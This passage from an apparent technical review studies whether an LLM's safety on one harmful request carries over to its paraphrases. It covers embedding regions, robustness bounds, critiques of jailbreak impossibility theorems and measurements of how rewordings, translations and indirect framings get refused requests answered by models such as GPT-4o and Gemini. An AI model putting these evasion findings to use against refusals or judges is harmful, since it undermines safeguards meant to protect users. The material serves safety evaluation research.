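The convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex region containing them, would be more precise, but the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The researchers tested this on two classification tasks. In one, a small neural network had to recognise questions that ask whether the speaker is talking to a machine, and in the other, medical queries. The network's inputs were sentence vectors with 30 coordinates. For each region, a program called a verifier tried to prove that the network gives every point the same label. The table shows the share of regions for which the proof succeeded, and the share of newly generated variants that fell inside any region, proved or not.

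| Region | Robot questions: proved / covered | Medical queries: proved / covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cube of r = 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% / 1.95% | 97.86% / 0.09% |
| Cube of r = 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% / 38.47% | 5.00% / 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence and its variants | 1.80% / 47.67% | 50.09% / 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class, cut down to exclude the other class | 0.00% / 50.91% | 0.00% / 37.13% |

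The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost nothing except the sentences at their centres. Cubes ten times as wide contain more sentences, but in 30 dimensions they have 10³⁰ times the volume, and nearly all the proofs fail. For robot questions, the boxes have an average volume close to that of the larger cubes, yet they cover more variants and are slightly easier to verify, so the shape of a region matters as well as its size. For medical queries, the boxes are easier to verify than the larger cubes but cover hardly any more variants.

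A more precise verifier certified 11.69% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical queries. When Casadio and colleagues also trained the network on difficult points inside the boxes, these figures rose to 45.12% and 82.24%.

The coverage figures are harder to interpret. For robot questions, the new variants were all typing errors and small word-level changes, the same kinds that the researchers use to build boxes. The 47.67% coverage is therefore weak evidence about free rewordings. In a later experiment, they added rewordings by the language model Vicuna and counted only variants inside proved regions. The best result was 21.65% for robot questions and 70.6% for medical queries. But the totals (44,013 and 15,530) match the numbers of variants used to build the boxes. A box contains the variants that define it, so coverage was bound to be close to the share of boxes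 proved (21.89% and 73.47%). We still don't know how many fresh paraphrases the proved regions would contain.

Casadio and colleagues check whether regions contain sentences with the wrong meaning by measuring the embedding error, which is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class. The error was at most 0.09% (3 of 3,400 regions), and it was zero for medical queries. This is encouraging, but the test sentences came from a class the researchers describe as "all other sentences", plus variants of those sentences. Sentences edited to reverse their meaning would be a harder test.

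### How close safe and unsafe prompts lie

Kim and colleagues took 939 unsafe prompts from an existing dataset and asked GPT-4 to turn each one into five safe prompts by changing only a small part of it. For each unsafe prompt, they kept the safe version whose vector was closest to its own. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

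Raw cosines aren't comparable between encoders. With one encoder, ST5-Base, two prompts chosen at random have an average cosine of 0.721, while with another, SBERT-all, the average is 0.092. The researchers therefore rescale the cosine as

normalised similarity = (cos − m) / (1 − m),

where m is the average for random pairs. A value of 0 means that two prompts are no more alike than a random pair, and 1 means that their vectors point in the same direction.

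Across eleven encoders, the average normalised similarity between an unsafe prompt and its closest safe version ranged from 0.571 for LLM2vec-Mistral to 0.732 for a supervised version of SimCSE. Safe and unsafe prompts can therefore be much closer to each other than to an ordinary prompt. The true figures are probably higher, because the closest of five safe versions is unlikely to be the closest safe prompt that exists. GPT-4 also made some larger edits than the instructions allowed. For example, it turned a question about how to cause a human the most pain into one about how to help someone in pain feel better.

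Encoders separate some kinds of prompt pairs better than others. Kim and colleagues also compared 250 matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, in ten groups. The average normalised similarity was 0.359 for pairs that differed in a figurative use of a word, so the encoders did tell these apart to some extent. It was 0.592 for pairs that differed in context, such as questions about stealing a car with and without the words "in GTA 4" (a video game), and 0.637 for pairs of questions about history, such as why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to.

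Larger versions of the same encoder gave lower similarities (0.682 for the smallest ST5 model and 0.596 for the largest), so better encoders may reduce the problem. But even with the largest model, many unsafe prompts have a close safe neighbour, and a ball around one will often include the other.

### Generated paraphrases

Researchers can avoid regions altogether and list the neighbours one by one. A generator G, usually a language model, writes candidate rewordings of x, and a check J decides which of them keep the intent:

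N(x) = {z ∈ G(x) : J(x, z) = "same request"}.

For x, the candidates might include the request to forge a certificate, which passes the check, and "How do I ask my boss for a day off?", which doesn't. There is a natural radius only if the check produces a score, in which case the cut-off serves as the radius.

In *ASSERT*, Mei, Levy and Wang (2023) built neighbourhoods of this kind for questions about physical safety. They had language models write up to five equivalent versions of each of 1,095 safe and 370 unsafe scenarios, and human experts verified the results. They kept these separate from a second collection of related scenarios, in which a model had replaced the situation or the action with a new one. The distinction is useful because two different requests can be equally dangerous, and a change in a model's behaviour between them is less surprising than a change between equivalent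 versions of one request.

If the check is reliable, a generated set passes the test of intent better than any of the other definitions, and it can include rewordings that share no content words with x. But it is only a sample of N(x). Even a large set leaves out whatever the generator tends not to write, which may include slang, other languages and the odd phrasings an attacker would look for. A finite list can support a claim about distributional robustness if it is a random sample from the stated distribution, but it can't establish worst-case robustness over everything people might write.

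### Checking that the intent survives

Which prompts count as neighbours then depends on J. The check that needs the least compute is a similarity score such as ROUGE-1, which measures what share of the words in one text also appear in the other. The wizard's note, which is a joke, contains 11 of the 12 words in x and scores 0.92. The request to forge a certificate, which is a paraphrase of x, contains 2 of them and scores 0.17, so a filter based on word overlap would keep the note and discard the paraphrase.

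Cosine similarity does better in principle, but its results depend heavily on the encoder and the cut-off. Casadio and colleagues discarded variants whose cosine with the original was 0.6 or less. This kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions with one encoder and 82% with another. With the first encoder it kept 99% of the variants with word-level edits, so it discarded a far larger share of rewritten sentences than of lightly edited ones. Some of the rewordings were rightly discarded, but the same cut-off would accept many reversed requests. If we undo the rescaling in Kim and colleagues' results, the average cosine between an unsafe prompt and its closest safe version is about 0.71 for SBERT-all and 0.91 for ST5-Base. With ST5-Base, a cut-off of 0.6 would accept nearly any two prompts as paraphrases.

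A language model can also check a paraphrase by reading both prompts and judging whether they make the same request. It can use context that cosine similarity misses, but it makes its own errors. Larsen's two judges, which labelled responses as refusals or compliance, disagreed on about one response in nine, and judging intent is hardly easier. If similar models write and check the paraphrases, they may make the same mistakes. Vicuna, for instance, reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which no longer asks whether the listener is human.

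Text can also manipulate the model that judges it. Maloyan reports that an automated attack on language-model judges succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases. Those judges were evaluating answers rather than comparing intents, so the figure doesn't directly apply here. But a prompt whose purpose is disguised well enough to get past the tested model may well get past a similar model used as the judge.

People are the usual standard of comparison, and they disagree too. Casadio and colleagues had two annotators examine 290 pairs of original and altered sentences and decide, among other things, whether the altered sentence still belonged to the original's class. For robot questions that Vicuna had been told simply to rephrase, one annotator said yes for 78% and no for 20%, while the other said yes for 70% and no for 24%. They were unsure about the rest.

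Over all the pairs, the two annotators' agreement on this question was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the problem is that two prompts can be similar in meaning but make different requests. Both annotators gave a high similarity score to a pair in which the original asked whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human" and the new version replaced "you" with "it". The new version keeps the topic but no longer asks the chatbot what it is. Annotators working on safety should therefore judge directly whether two prompts make the same request, and their instructions must specify which details matter. For example, the request to forge a certificate doesn't mention tomorrow, and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether that makes it a different request.

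### Why chains of paraphrases drift

Such cases arise because similarity of meaning comes in degrees, while membership of N(x) is all or nothing. Wherever someone puts the cut-off, being a neighbour need not be transitive: y can be a neighbour of x, and z a neighbour of y, when z is not a neighbour of x. Consider this chain:

1. "Write a fake doctor's note so that I can skip work tomorrow."
2. "Write a note that will get me out of work tomorrow."
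3. "Write a note asking my boss for tomorrow off."
4. "How do I ask my boss for a day off?"

Each prompt is a tolerable paraphrase of the one before, but the first asks for a forgery and the last is entirely innocent.

The distances described above behave in the same way. With a Levenshtein radius of r, a chain of k steps can end as many as k × r edits from its starting point. Cosine similarity can also fall quickly. If consecutive prompts in a chain have a cosine of 0.9, their vectors are about 26 degrees apart. After two steps in the same direction, the cosine with the original prompt is 0.62, and after three it is 0.22, which for some encoders is only slightly above the average for random pairs.

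A tester who wants many paraphrases should therefore generate each one from x, as Mei and colleagues do, and compare it with x. Repeatedly rewording the latest paraphrase, and comparing each new one only with the one before it, would let harmless requests into the neighbourhood of a harmful one, and could also let in harmful requests unrelated to x.

For the same reason, N(y) generally differs from N(x) even when y belongs to N(x). Even if a model is ε-safe on every prompt in N(x), a user who rewords one of those prompts may produce a prompt outside the set.

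## When would safety on one prompt imply safety on its paraphrases?

Suppose that someone has settled on a definition of N(x). Worst-case robustness is then the statement

p(x′) ≤ ε for every x′ in N(x).

Distributional robustness also needs a distribution D over N(x) and a share η of prompts on which the model may fail:

Pr[p(x′) > ε] ≤ η for x′ drawn from D.

Worst-case robustness implies distributional robustness for every D, even with η = 0. The converse fails because D may give the dangerous wordings little weight. With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, a user whose wordings follow D could face an average harm probability of 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1. This is about 0.0101, or roughly a hundred times ε, and nearly all of it comes from the exempt 1%.

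A low average harm probability over D can also leave a substantial share of the prompts above ε. If the average is m, Markov's inequality guarantees only that this share is at most m/ε. For example, an average of 0.00001 allows up to 10% of the prompts to exceed 0.0001.

### A model that is safe on x and unsafe on x′

Let x be the request for a fake doctor's note, and let x′ be "I want tomorrow off. Make up a sick note that looks as if a doctor signed it." Suppose N(x) contains only these two prompts, D picks each with probability 1/2, and a model has p(x) = 0.0001 and p(x′) = 0.9999.

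With ε = 0.0001, this model is ε-safe on x. It isn't worst-case robust, because it nearly always writes the note for x′, and it isn't distributionally robust for any η below 0.5. The definition of a language model allows such a model, and a developer could build something close to it by training a model to refuse only the exact prompts on a test list.

Adding more wordings to the list doesn't make the argument valid, since the model could still comply with one that isn't on it. A random sample from D can support a claim about distributional robustness, but only with the extra premise that the sample was drawn at random.

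To extend a safety guarantee from x to x′, we need a premise that links the model's behaviour on the two prompts. Several premises would do this, but they differ in how small a bound they give for x′ when ε is small.

### Similar response distributions

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(x, x′) = max over sets A of |Pr(A | x) − Pr(A | x′)|,

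where A is a set of responses. It is 0 if the model responds to both prompts in the same way and 1 if the two prompts have no possible response in common. "The response is harmful" is one such event. So if TV(x, x′) ≤ δ and the same judge labels both sets of responses,

p(x′) ≤ p(x) + δ.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states a general form of this inequality and a corollary about margins. Applied to harm, the corollary means that a model is ε-safe on x′ if p(x) is at least δ below ε. This is possible only if δ ≤ ε, which is a severe requirement when ε is 0.0001.

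To see how severe, we can use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(Pr(y | x) / Pr(y | x′)) over responses y drawn for x. Its unit is the nat. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, and Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a bound on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

Suppose a rewording changes the next-token probabilities by an average of 0.001 nats per token over 200 tokens. The total is 0.2 nats, which gives δ = √0.1, or about 0.32. A model with p(x) = 0.0001 could then have a harm probability of 0.32 on x′. For this calculation to give δ = 0.0001, the divergence would have to be 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

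For rare events, we can get a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality gives. The divergence between the two distributions of labels (harmful or harmless) can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions of responses, and solving this condition for p(x′) gives an upper limit of 0.18. If the 0.2 nats are an average over responses to x′ instead of x, the limit is 0.04, which is still 400 times ε.

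The requirement of a common judge is also stronger than it looks, because many judges read the prompt along with the response. "Yes" is a dangerous answer to "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" and the right answer to "Is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia?", although both questions ask for the same information. With such a judge, the bound on p(x′) needs an extra term for responses that are harmful as answers to x′ but not to x.

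However, safety does not require a small total variation distance. If a model replies in the user's language, its responses to x and to a French translation of x hardly overlap, so the distance is close to 1 even if the model always refuses. We could avoid this by grouping responses with the same meaning and comparing the probabilities of the groups, but then the judge must give every response in a group the same label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) defines this property for guard models, which are separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. A guard model has the property if its safety scores for a response and all paraphrases of that response are on the same side of 0.5. A guard model that labels everything safe has this property, so the judge must be accurate as well as consistent.

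### Similar probabilities for each harmful response

An alternative is to limit how much more likely each harmful response can become. Suppose that for every harmful response y,

Pr(y | x′) ≤ e^λ × Pr(y | x).

Adding up both sides over all harmful responses gives

p(x′) ≤ e^λ × p(x).

Because this bound multiplies p(x) instead of adding to it, a small probability can stay small. With p(x) = 0.0001 and λ = 2, p(x′) is at most 0.00074. The bound becomes useless when λ reaches 9.2, because the limit on p(x′) is then 1.

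However, λ grows with the length of the response. If a rewording can raise the probability of each token by at most about 1% (a factor of e^0.01), then λ is 2 for a response of 200 tokens. If it can raise each probability by about 5% (a factor of e^0.05), λ is 10 for the same response and the bound gives no information. There may also be no finite λ, because software that excludes unlikely tokens can make a harmful response impossible for x but possible for x′.

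The premise is stronger than necessary because it limits the ratio for every harmful response. If every harmful response to x′ is also possible for x, then p(x′)/p(x) equals the average of Pr(y | x′)/Pr(y | x) over the harmful responses that the model gives to x. This average can stay small despite a few large ratios if the responses with those ratios are rare enough. But estimating it requires a good sample of harmful responses to x, which are hard to obtain if the model is safe on x.

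### A limit on how fast the odds of harm change

We can also put the limit on p itself. The log-odds of harm are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the premise is that they change by at most K per unit of distance between prompts:

|log-odds(x′) − log-odds(x)| ≤ K × d(x, x′).

For every x′ within a radius r of x, this gives

p(x′) ≤ e^(K·r) p(x) / (1 − p(x) + e^(K·r) p(x)).

With p(x) = 0.0001 and K·r = 5, p(x′) can be as high as about 0.015, nearly 150 times p(x). Maloyan associates paraphrasing with cosine distances of 0.05 to 0.2. At a radius of 0.2, K·r = 5 means K is 25.

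A tester could allow for this by setting a stricter limit on p(x). To guarantee p(x′) ≤ 0.0001 when K·r = 5, the tester must show that p(x) is at most 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. By the Clopper-Pearson method, this takes about 5.5 million responses to x, all harmless, instead of 36,900.

| Premise | Example | Limit on p(x′) if p(x) = 0.0001 | Largest constant that keeps p(x′) ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most δ | δ = 0.32 | 0.32 | δ = 0.0009 |
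| Likelihood ratio at most e^λ | λ = 2 | 0.00074 | λ = 2.3 |
| Log-odds change at most K·r | K·r = 5 | 0.015 | K·r = 2.3 |

If any of these premises holds for all but a fraction η of the prompts drawn from D, then the limit on p(x′) also holds for all but a fraction η of them.

The premise about log-odds nearly assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it concerns the harm probability directly. A tester can refute a proposed K with one pair of prompts but can't confirm it by testing pairs, since the next pair may violate it. When a rewording raises a small harm probability a thousandfold, K × d(x, x′) must be at least 6.9. Angell and colleagues' estimates sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude under rewording, which rules out low values of K for some requests.

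### What is known about δ, λ and K

None of the works discussed here bounds δ, λ or K for an aligned model's full responses to a harmful request and its paraphrases. They do contain bounds on one step of the computation, assumptions about other steps, and some averages for ordinary requests.

The easiest step to bound is the last one inside the network. At each token, the model has turned the text so far into a vector h, its final hidden state, and it multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. *Asymmetric Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the bound

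TV(next token) ≤ (‖W‖ / √2) × ‖h − h′‖.

*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) gives a similar bound on the score of each word, where the constant is the length of the longest word vector. Anyone who has a model's weights can compute these constants. But both bounds start from the hidden state h, so we would also need to know how far a paraphrase moves it. They also cover only one token, while a harmful response may need hundreds.

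Other work assumes the missing part. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) treats step-by-step reasoning as a function f(h, x) that the model applies repeatedly, and assumes that

‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖.

If γ is below 1, changing the input has an effect of at most C‖x₁ − x₂‖ / (1 − γ), however many steps the model takes. If γ is above 1, the same inequality allows the effect to grow exponentially with the number of steps. The paper assumes, based on earlier work, that γ is below 1 for a well-trained model.

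*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) defends a related assumption by claiming that paraphrases produce "only modest changes in next-token probabilities". That may be good enough for choosing between continuations by their likelihood, which is the paper's purpose. But for safety, a change of 0.01 in the probability of harm would be a hundred times an ε of 0.0001.

In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring λ. They sampled 5,000 ordinary requests, had GPT-3.5 write 20 paraphrases of each, and recorded 30-token responses from eight models. For each response, they replaced the prompt that produced it with another wording of the same request and computed how much the response's log-probability changed. The table gives the average size of the change per token, in nats.

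| Model | Base version | Chat or instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.252 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.249 | 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.242 | 0.296 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.281 | 0.633 |

For the chat and instruct versions, this adds up to between 8.9 and 19.8 nats over 30 tokens. A λ that covered every response and every pair of wordings would have to be at least that large, and even λ = 8.9 would allow the probability of harm to rise from 0.0001 to about 0.7. A λ for harmful responses alone could be smaller or larger, but we can't tell which from these data.

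The figures also suggest that the 0.001 nats per token assumed in the Pinsker example was optimistic. KL divergence averages the signed changes, so it can be smaller than the average size of a change, but it would have to be hundreds of times smaller for that assumption to hold. In all four families, the version with further training was more sensitive to paraphrase than the base version. This may be because further training concentrates probability on fewer responses, so a small shift in preference between them greatly changes their log-probabilities.

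*Compared to What?* (2026) reports KL divergences for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B only after subtracting the divergence produced by a baseline change to the prompt. The largest difference was 0.505, for the 70B model on prompts with a change labelled "uncertain". The raw divergence was at least that large, because the baseline divergence can't be negative. If the unit is nats, Pinsker's inequality can't give a δ below 0.5 in that case.

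### Why a low K conflicts with telling requests apart

A developer might try to train a model to have a low K. This is possible in principle if K limits only the odds of a harmful response. A model that refuses to write the fake doctor's note but writes the fake wizard's note has a harm probability near zero on both prompts, so its log-odds of harm needn't change much between them. But general smoothness bounds, such as those on hidden states, limit how much any of the model's responses can change between prompts, and the responses to these two should be completely different.

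We want the model to comply with the doctor's note with probability at most 0.0001, and with the wizard's note with probability at least, say, 0.99. The log-odds of compliance are then at most −9.2 and at least 4.6, a difference of at least 13.8. In the invented vectors used earlier, the two prompts are 0.03 apart, so K for compliance has to be at least 460. The request to forge a medical certificate is 0.27 away from the doctor's note. Over that distance, a K of 460 allows the log-odds to change by 124, so we can't infer from the model's refusal of the doctor's note whether it will forge the certificate.

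Suppose instead that K·r is 5 at a radius of 0.27. K is then 18.5, and the log-odds of compliance can change by at most 0.56 between the doctor's note and the wizard's note. If the probability of compliance is 0.0001 for the first, it is at most 0.00017 for the second. So a low K over the whole ball protects the paraphrases but leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The numbers are invented, but the close pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that Kim and colleagues collected suggest that the problem is real.

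The conflict arises because the region contains requests with different intents. If the low K applied only between true paraphrases, compliance could still change abruptly where the intent changes. One way to express this is with a distance that gives some differences more weight than others. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025), a study of how to write robust prompts for ordinary tasks, uses the distance

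d(x, x′) = ‖W Δ(x, x′)‖,

where Δ represents the differences between the components of the two prompts and W is a matrix of weights chosen for x. If W gave a large weight to replacing "doctor's" with "wizard's" and a small one to replacing "write" with "make up", the wizard's note would be far from x and the paraphrases would be close. A low K would then be compatible with the right response to each. But to choose W, someone has to know which changes alter the intent, and that is the same problem as defining N(x).

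### What the impossibility results rule out

Some theoretical results that seem to rule out worst-case robustness under any alignment training rely on assumptions that make their conclusions much narrower.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call alignment support-preserving if every response that the base model could give is still possible afterwards. They prove that if the base model has a positive probability of responding harmfully to a prompt, the aligned model does too. Such alignment multiplies the probability of each harmful response by a positive factor, so their total probability can't become zero.

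This theorem applies to any prompt individually and doesn't connect a prompt with its paraphrases. It rules out ε = 0 wherever the base model can produce harm but leaves every positive ε possible. Suppose the base model responds harmfully to x 30% of the time, and training multiplies the odds of harm by e⁻²⁰. Every response is still possible, but p(x) is now about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Dutt and colleagues also argue that if a filter can query the model at most q times per prompt, the harm rate must stay above some positive constant. As worded, this is false, because a filter could ignore the model and always return the same refusal. The claim is more plausible for filters that must return one of the model's own responses, but then the constant can be tiny. If p(x) = 0.01 and a filter with a perfect judge draws four responses, it must return a harmful one only when all four are harmful, which happens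 with probability 10⁻⁸.

In their experiments, a filter that chose the response with the lowest keyword-based risk score reduced the harm rate of Nemotron-3-Super from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 queries and 9% with 64. The rate was still falling between 16 and 64 queries, although they interpret the results as a plateau above zero. Keywords also determined which outputs counted as harmful, so false alarms could account for some of the remaining 9%.

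Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, do consider changes of wording. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on some task, and a query, which is the text around it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. The allowed changes include many paraphrases, but also fictional scenarios and other framings that go well beyond rewording. An attack that succeeds in their setting may therefore have no equivalent among true paraphrases.

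They represent the model's behaviour on a prompt as a point whose n coordinates are the probabilities of n possible responses. The point lies in the harmful zone if the harmful responses have a total probability of at least t. Su and colleagues assume that harmful responses remain possible after alignment, and that the attacker can move the point by up to a distance s towards the harmful zone. (They write ε for s.) For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

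1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + s√(n − 1))).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and a increases with the number of harmful responses. γ is the highest density of trained models, relative to an even spread over the whole space, in the part of the safe zone that the attacker can't reach.

Whether the bound is informative depends on γ. Take n = 10,001, s = 0.02 and a = 0, so that Φ(2) = 0.977. If γ is 1, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 0.977, but if γ is 50, the lower bound is about −0.14, which is uninformative because probabilities can't be negative. Alignment training is supposed to concentrate models in the part of the space that attackers can't reach, so if it works, γ should be high.

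Su and colleagues reply that this part of the space is small, because training data contain many more harmful responses than developers can match with safe ones. But the number of harmful responses doesn't determine their probability, because a model can give a single refusal a probability of 0.9999 however many harmful responses share the rest.

The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, how far an attacker can shift the model's response distribution. If paraphrases change that distribution by at most δ in total variation, and p(x) is below t − δ, then no paraphrase can enter the harmful zone. The theorem therefore allows a model to be robust to every paraphrase even if other changes to the query can jailbreak it. It also doesn't rule out progress against those other attacks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Su and colleagues' own change to alignment training reduced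 the average success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% across direct requests and ten kinds of attack.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat a prompt as a matrix of token vectors that can vary smoothly, although almost none of the matrices between two prompts correspond to any text. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to this matrix that moves the model from refusing towards answering without changing, to a first approximation, how it interprets the harmful meaning. The absence of such directions would be a kind of transfer condition, because if there were none along a path from x to x′ that preserves meaning, the model's internal signal for refusing or answering would be equal at both ends.

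Chen and colleagues prove that removing these directions completely can be incompatible with normal responses to harmless requests. The proof uses analytic functions, which can be written as a power series around every point. If two analytic functions are equal on a small open region, they are equal on the whole connected region around it. The model's attention and feed-forward layers must together match one analytic function near harmful inputs to remove the directions, and another near harmless inputs to respond normally. If the two functions differ, no choice of weights can satisfy both requirements exactly.

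The result is conditional, and Chen and colleagues don't prove that the two functions differ in every model. In models that send tokens through different subnetworks, the argument also covers only regions where the routing stays the same. More importantly, safety may not require exact removal, as they acknowledge. The function 1/(1 + e^(−100u)) is analytic and close to 1 for all u above 1, so it can't be exactly zero for all u below −1. But it is less than 10⁻⁴³ there, and ε-safety requires only small values.

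They also studied successful attacks of five types on five models, by moving gradually from the vectors of a refused prompt to those of its jailbreak version. Refusal-escape directions accounted for most of the shift towards answering. However, the researchers defined each prompt's harmful meaning by the direction that affected refusal before the attack added any tokens, so the escape direction was zero at the start and new effects on refusal from the added tokens counted as escape. They leave comparisons with failed attacks and harmless rewordings to future work, so we don't yet know whether ordinary paraphrases move prompts in these directions.

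## How often does a model's safety change when a request is reworded?

Since nobody has bounded how much a paraphrase can change p(x), researchers reword requests and count how often the model's behaviour changes. These counts can disprove worst-case robustness but can't prove it.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, into five surface forms:

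- the original English
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again
- a Chinese translation
- a mixture, with the noun phrases in Chinese and the rest in English
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by the language model DeepSeek-V3

They prepared all the wordings in advance and sent the same text to five models. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 0 and in at most 256 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses for harm, labelling a response unsafe if it gave practical help with the original request. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe response.

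| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | At least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

No form of request is the most dangerous for every model. Of the 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, only six show a significant difference after a correction for multiple testing. Five of these are decreases in unsafe results. The one increase is for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe. The tests may have missed smaller effects, because they were likely to detect a difference only when nearly four-fifths of the requests whose result changed moved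 in the same direction.

The last column shows the percentage of requests for which the model gave an unsafe response to at least one of the five forms. This is higher than the rate for the model's worst single form by between 3.3 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 12.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Even a tester who knew each model's worst form, and used only that one, would have missed the additional requests.

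### How requests can flip while the average stays flat

An invented example with four requests and three wordings shows how the union can be much larger than any single rate.

| Request | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| B | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| C | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe |
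| Share unsafe | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Between wordings 1 and 2, request A becomes safe and request B becomes unsafe, so the rate doesn't change. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe responses to 56 of the 370 requests in each of three forms (the original English, Chinese and the mixture), but 76 requests failed in at least one form. If a benchmark reports only the rates, readers can't tell this model from one that fails on the same 56 requests every time.

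Between 5.4% and 13.0% of all 370 requests were safe in their original form and unsafe in another. Of the requests that were safe in their original form, 6.4% to 15.2% were unsafe in another. The second range is closer to what a developer would want to know after a model has passed the original test.

The real failures overlap much more than those in the invented example. If the forms had failed independently, the unions would have been between 26% and 58%, but they were between 12% and 28%. Testing one form chosen at random finds 53% of a model's union on average, and testing three finds 85%. Testing only the original wording finds between 44% and 75%, depending on the model. Five forms find 100% by definition, because the union is measured over those five, so we can't infer how many wordings would be enough in general. The union can't shrink as a tester adds wordings, so unions from experiments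 with different numbers of wordings aren't comparable.

### Was the wording responsible?

A rewording is a fair test only if it keeps the meaning of the request. The judge found that 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the translations and 94.1% of the mixtures kept the original intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions did. Some of those questions had become abstract. Leaving out the rewordings that failed this check reduced the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 27.8% to 25.9% and made no difference for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. The same model judged both intent and harm, so its errors on the two may be related, but changes of meaning don't seem to explain much of the result.

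The forms are less varied than they appear, because three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation software. Two forms that share a translation error or an odd phrase will tend to succeed or fail together. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked the indirect questions separately. These alone added 1.1 to 4.6 points of new failures for the three models with published figures. Rewordings from unrelated sources might have produced a larger union of failures, but we can't tell from these data how much larger.

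Random errors by the judge could also flip labels without changing the average failure rate. If a model behaves identically on two wordings and the judge mislabels 3% of responses at random, about 6% of requests will get different labels, but the two failure rates will be the same on average. To test for this, the researchers sent each original prompt five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No request received an unsafe label that it hadn't received before, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their text. For these two models, random variation in the responses or the judge therefore can't account for new failures in 9.2% and 6.2% of requests.

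They didn't repeat the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. Repeating it would have been worthwhile, because in Larsen's experiment with four smaller models, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label over five runs at temperature 0. His three-way labels allow more flips, though, and some of the variation came from the judge.

Repetition also can't show whether the judge makes more mistakes in one language than another. Some reassurance comes from a human annotator who labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement on unsafe responses, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixture.

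The more serious limit is the temperature. The new failures are changes in the greedy response, which is weak evidence about p(x), so they may include requests on which the model was already fairly unsafe. Zhou and colleagues expect the union to grow at higher temperatures. It probably would, but so would the number of failures from repeating the original prompt, and the part due to wording could grow or shrink.

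### Twenty-five rewordings of a refused prompt

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tried many more rewordings of fewer requests. He began with 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, all asking for malicious material such as ransomware notes or keylogger code. He tested 25 rewordings of each prompt and coded the 3,274 responses by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

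| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings with partial or full compliance | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Original prompts with at least one such rewording | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Rewordings with compliance, ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Rewordings with compliance, keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Rewordings with compliance, malware code | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second row counts a prompt as failed if any of its 25 wordings failed. If every rewording had been equally likely to fail, 67% of the GPT-4o prompts and 74% of the GPT-4.1 prompts would have failed at least once. The actual shares were lower, so the failures were concentrated in certain prompts. All 71 GPT-4o failures came from 18 of the 65 prompts, an average of about four in 25 rewordings for each of those prompts.

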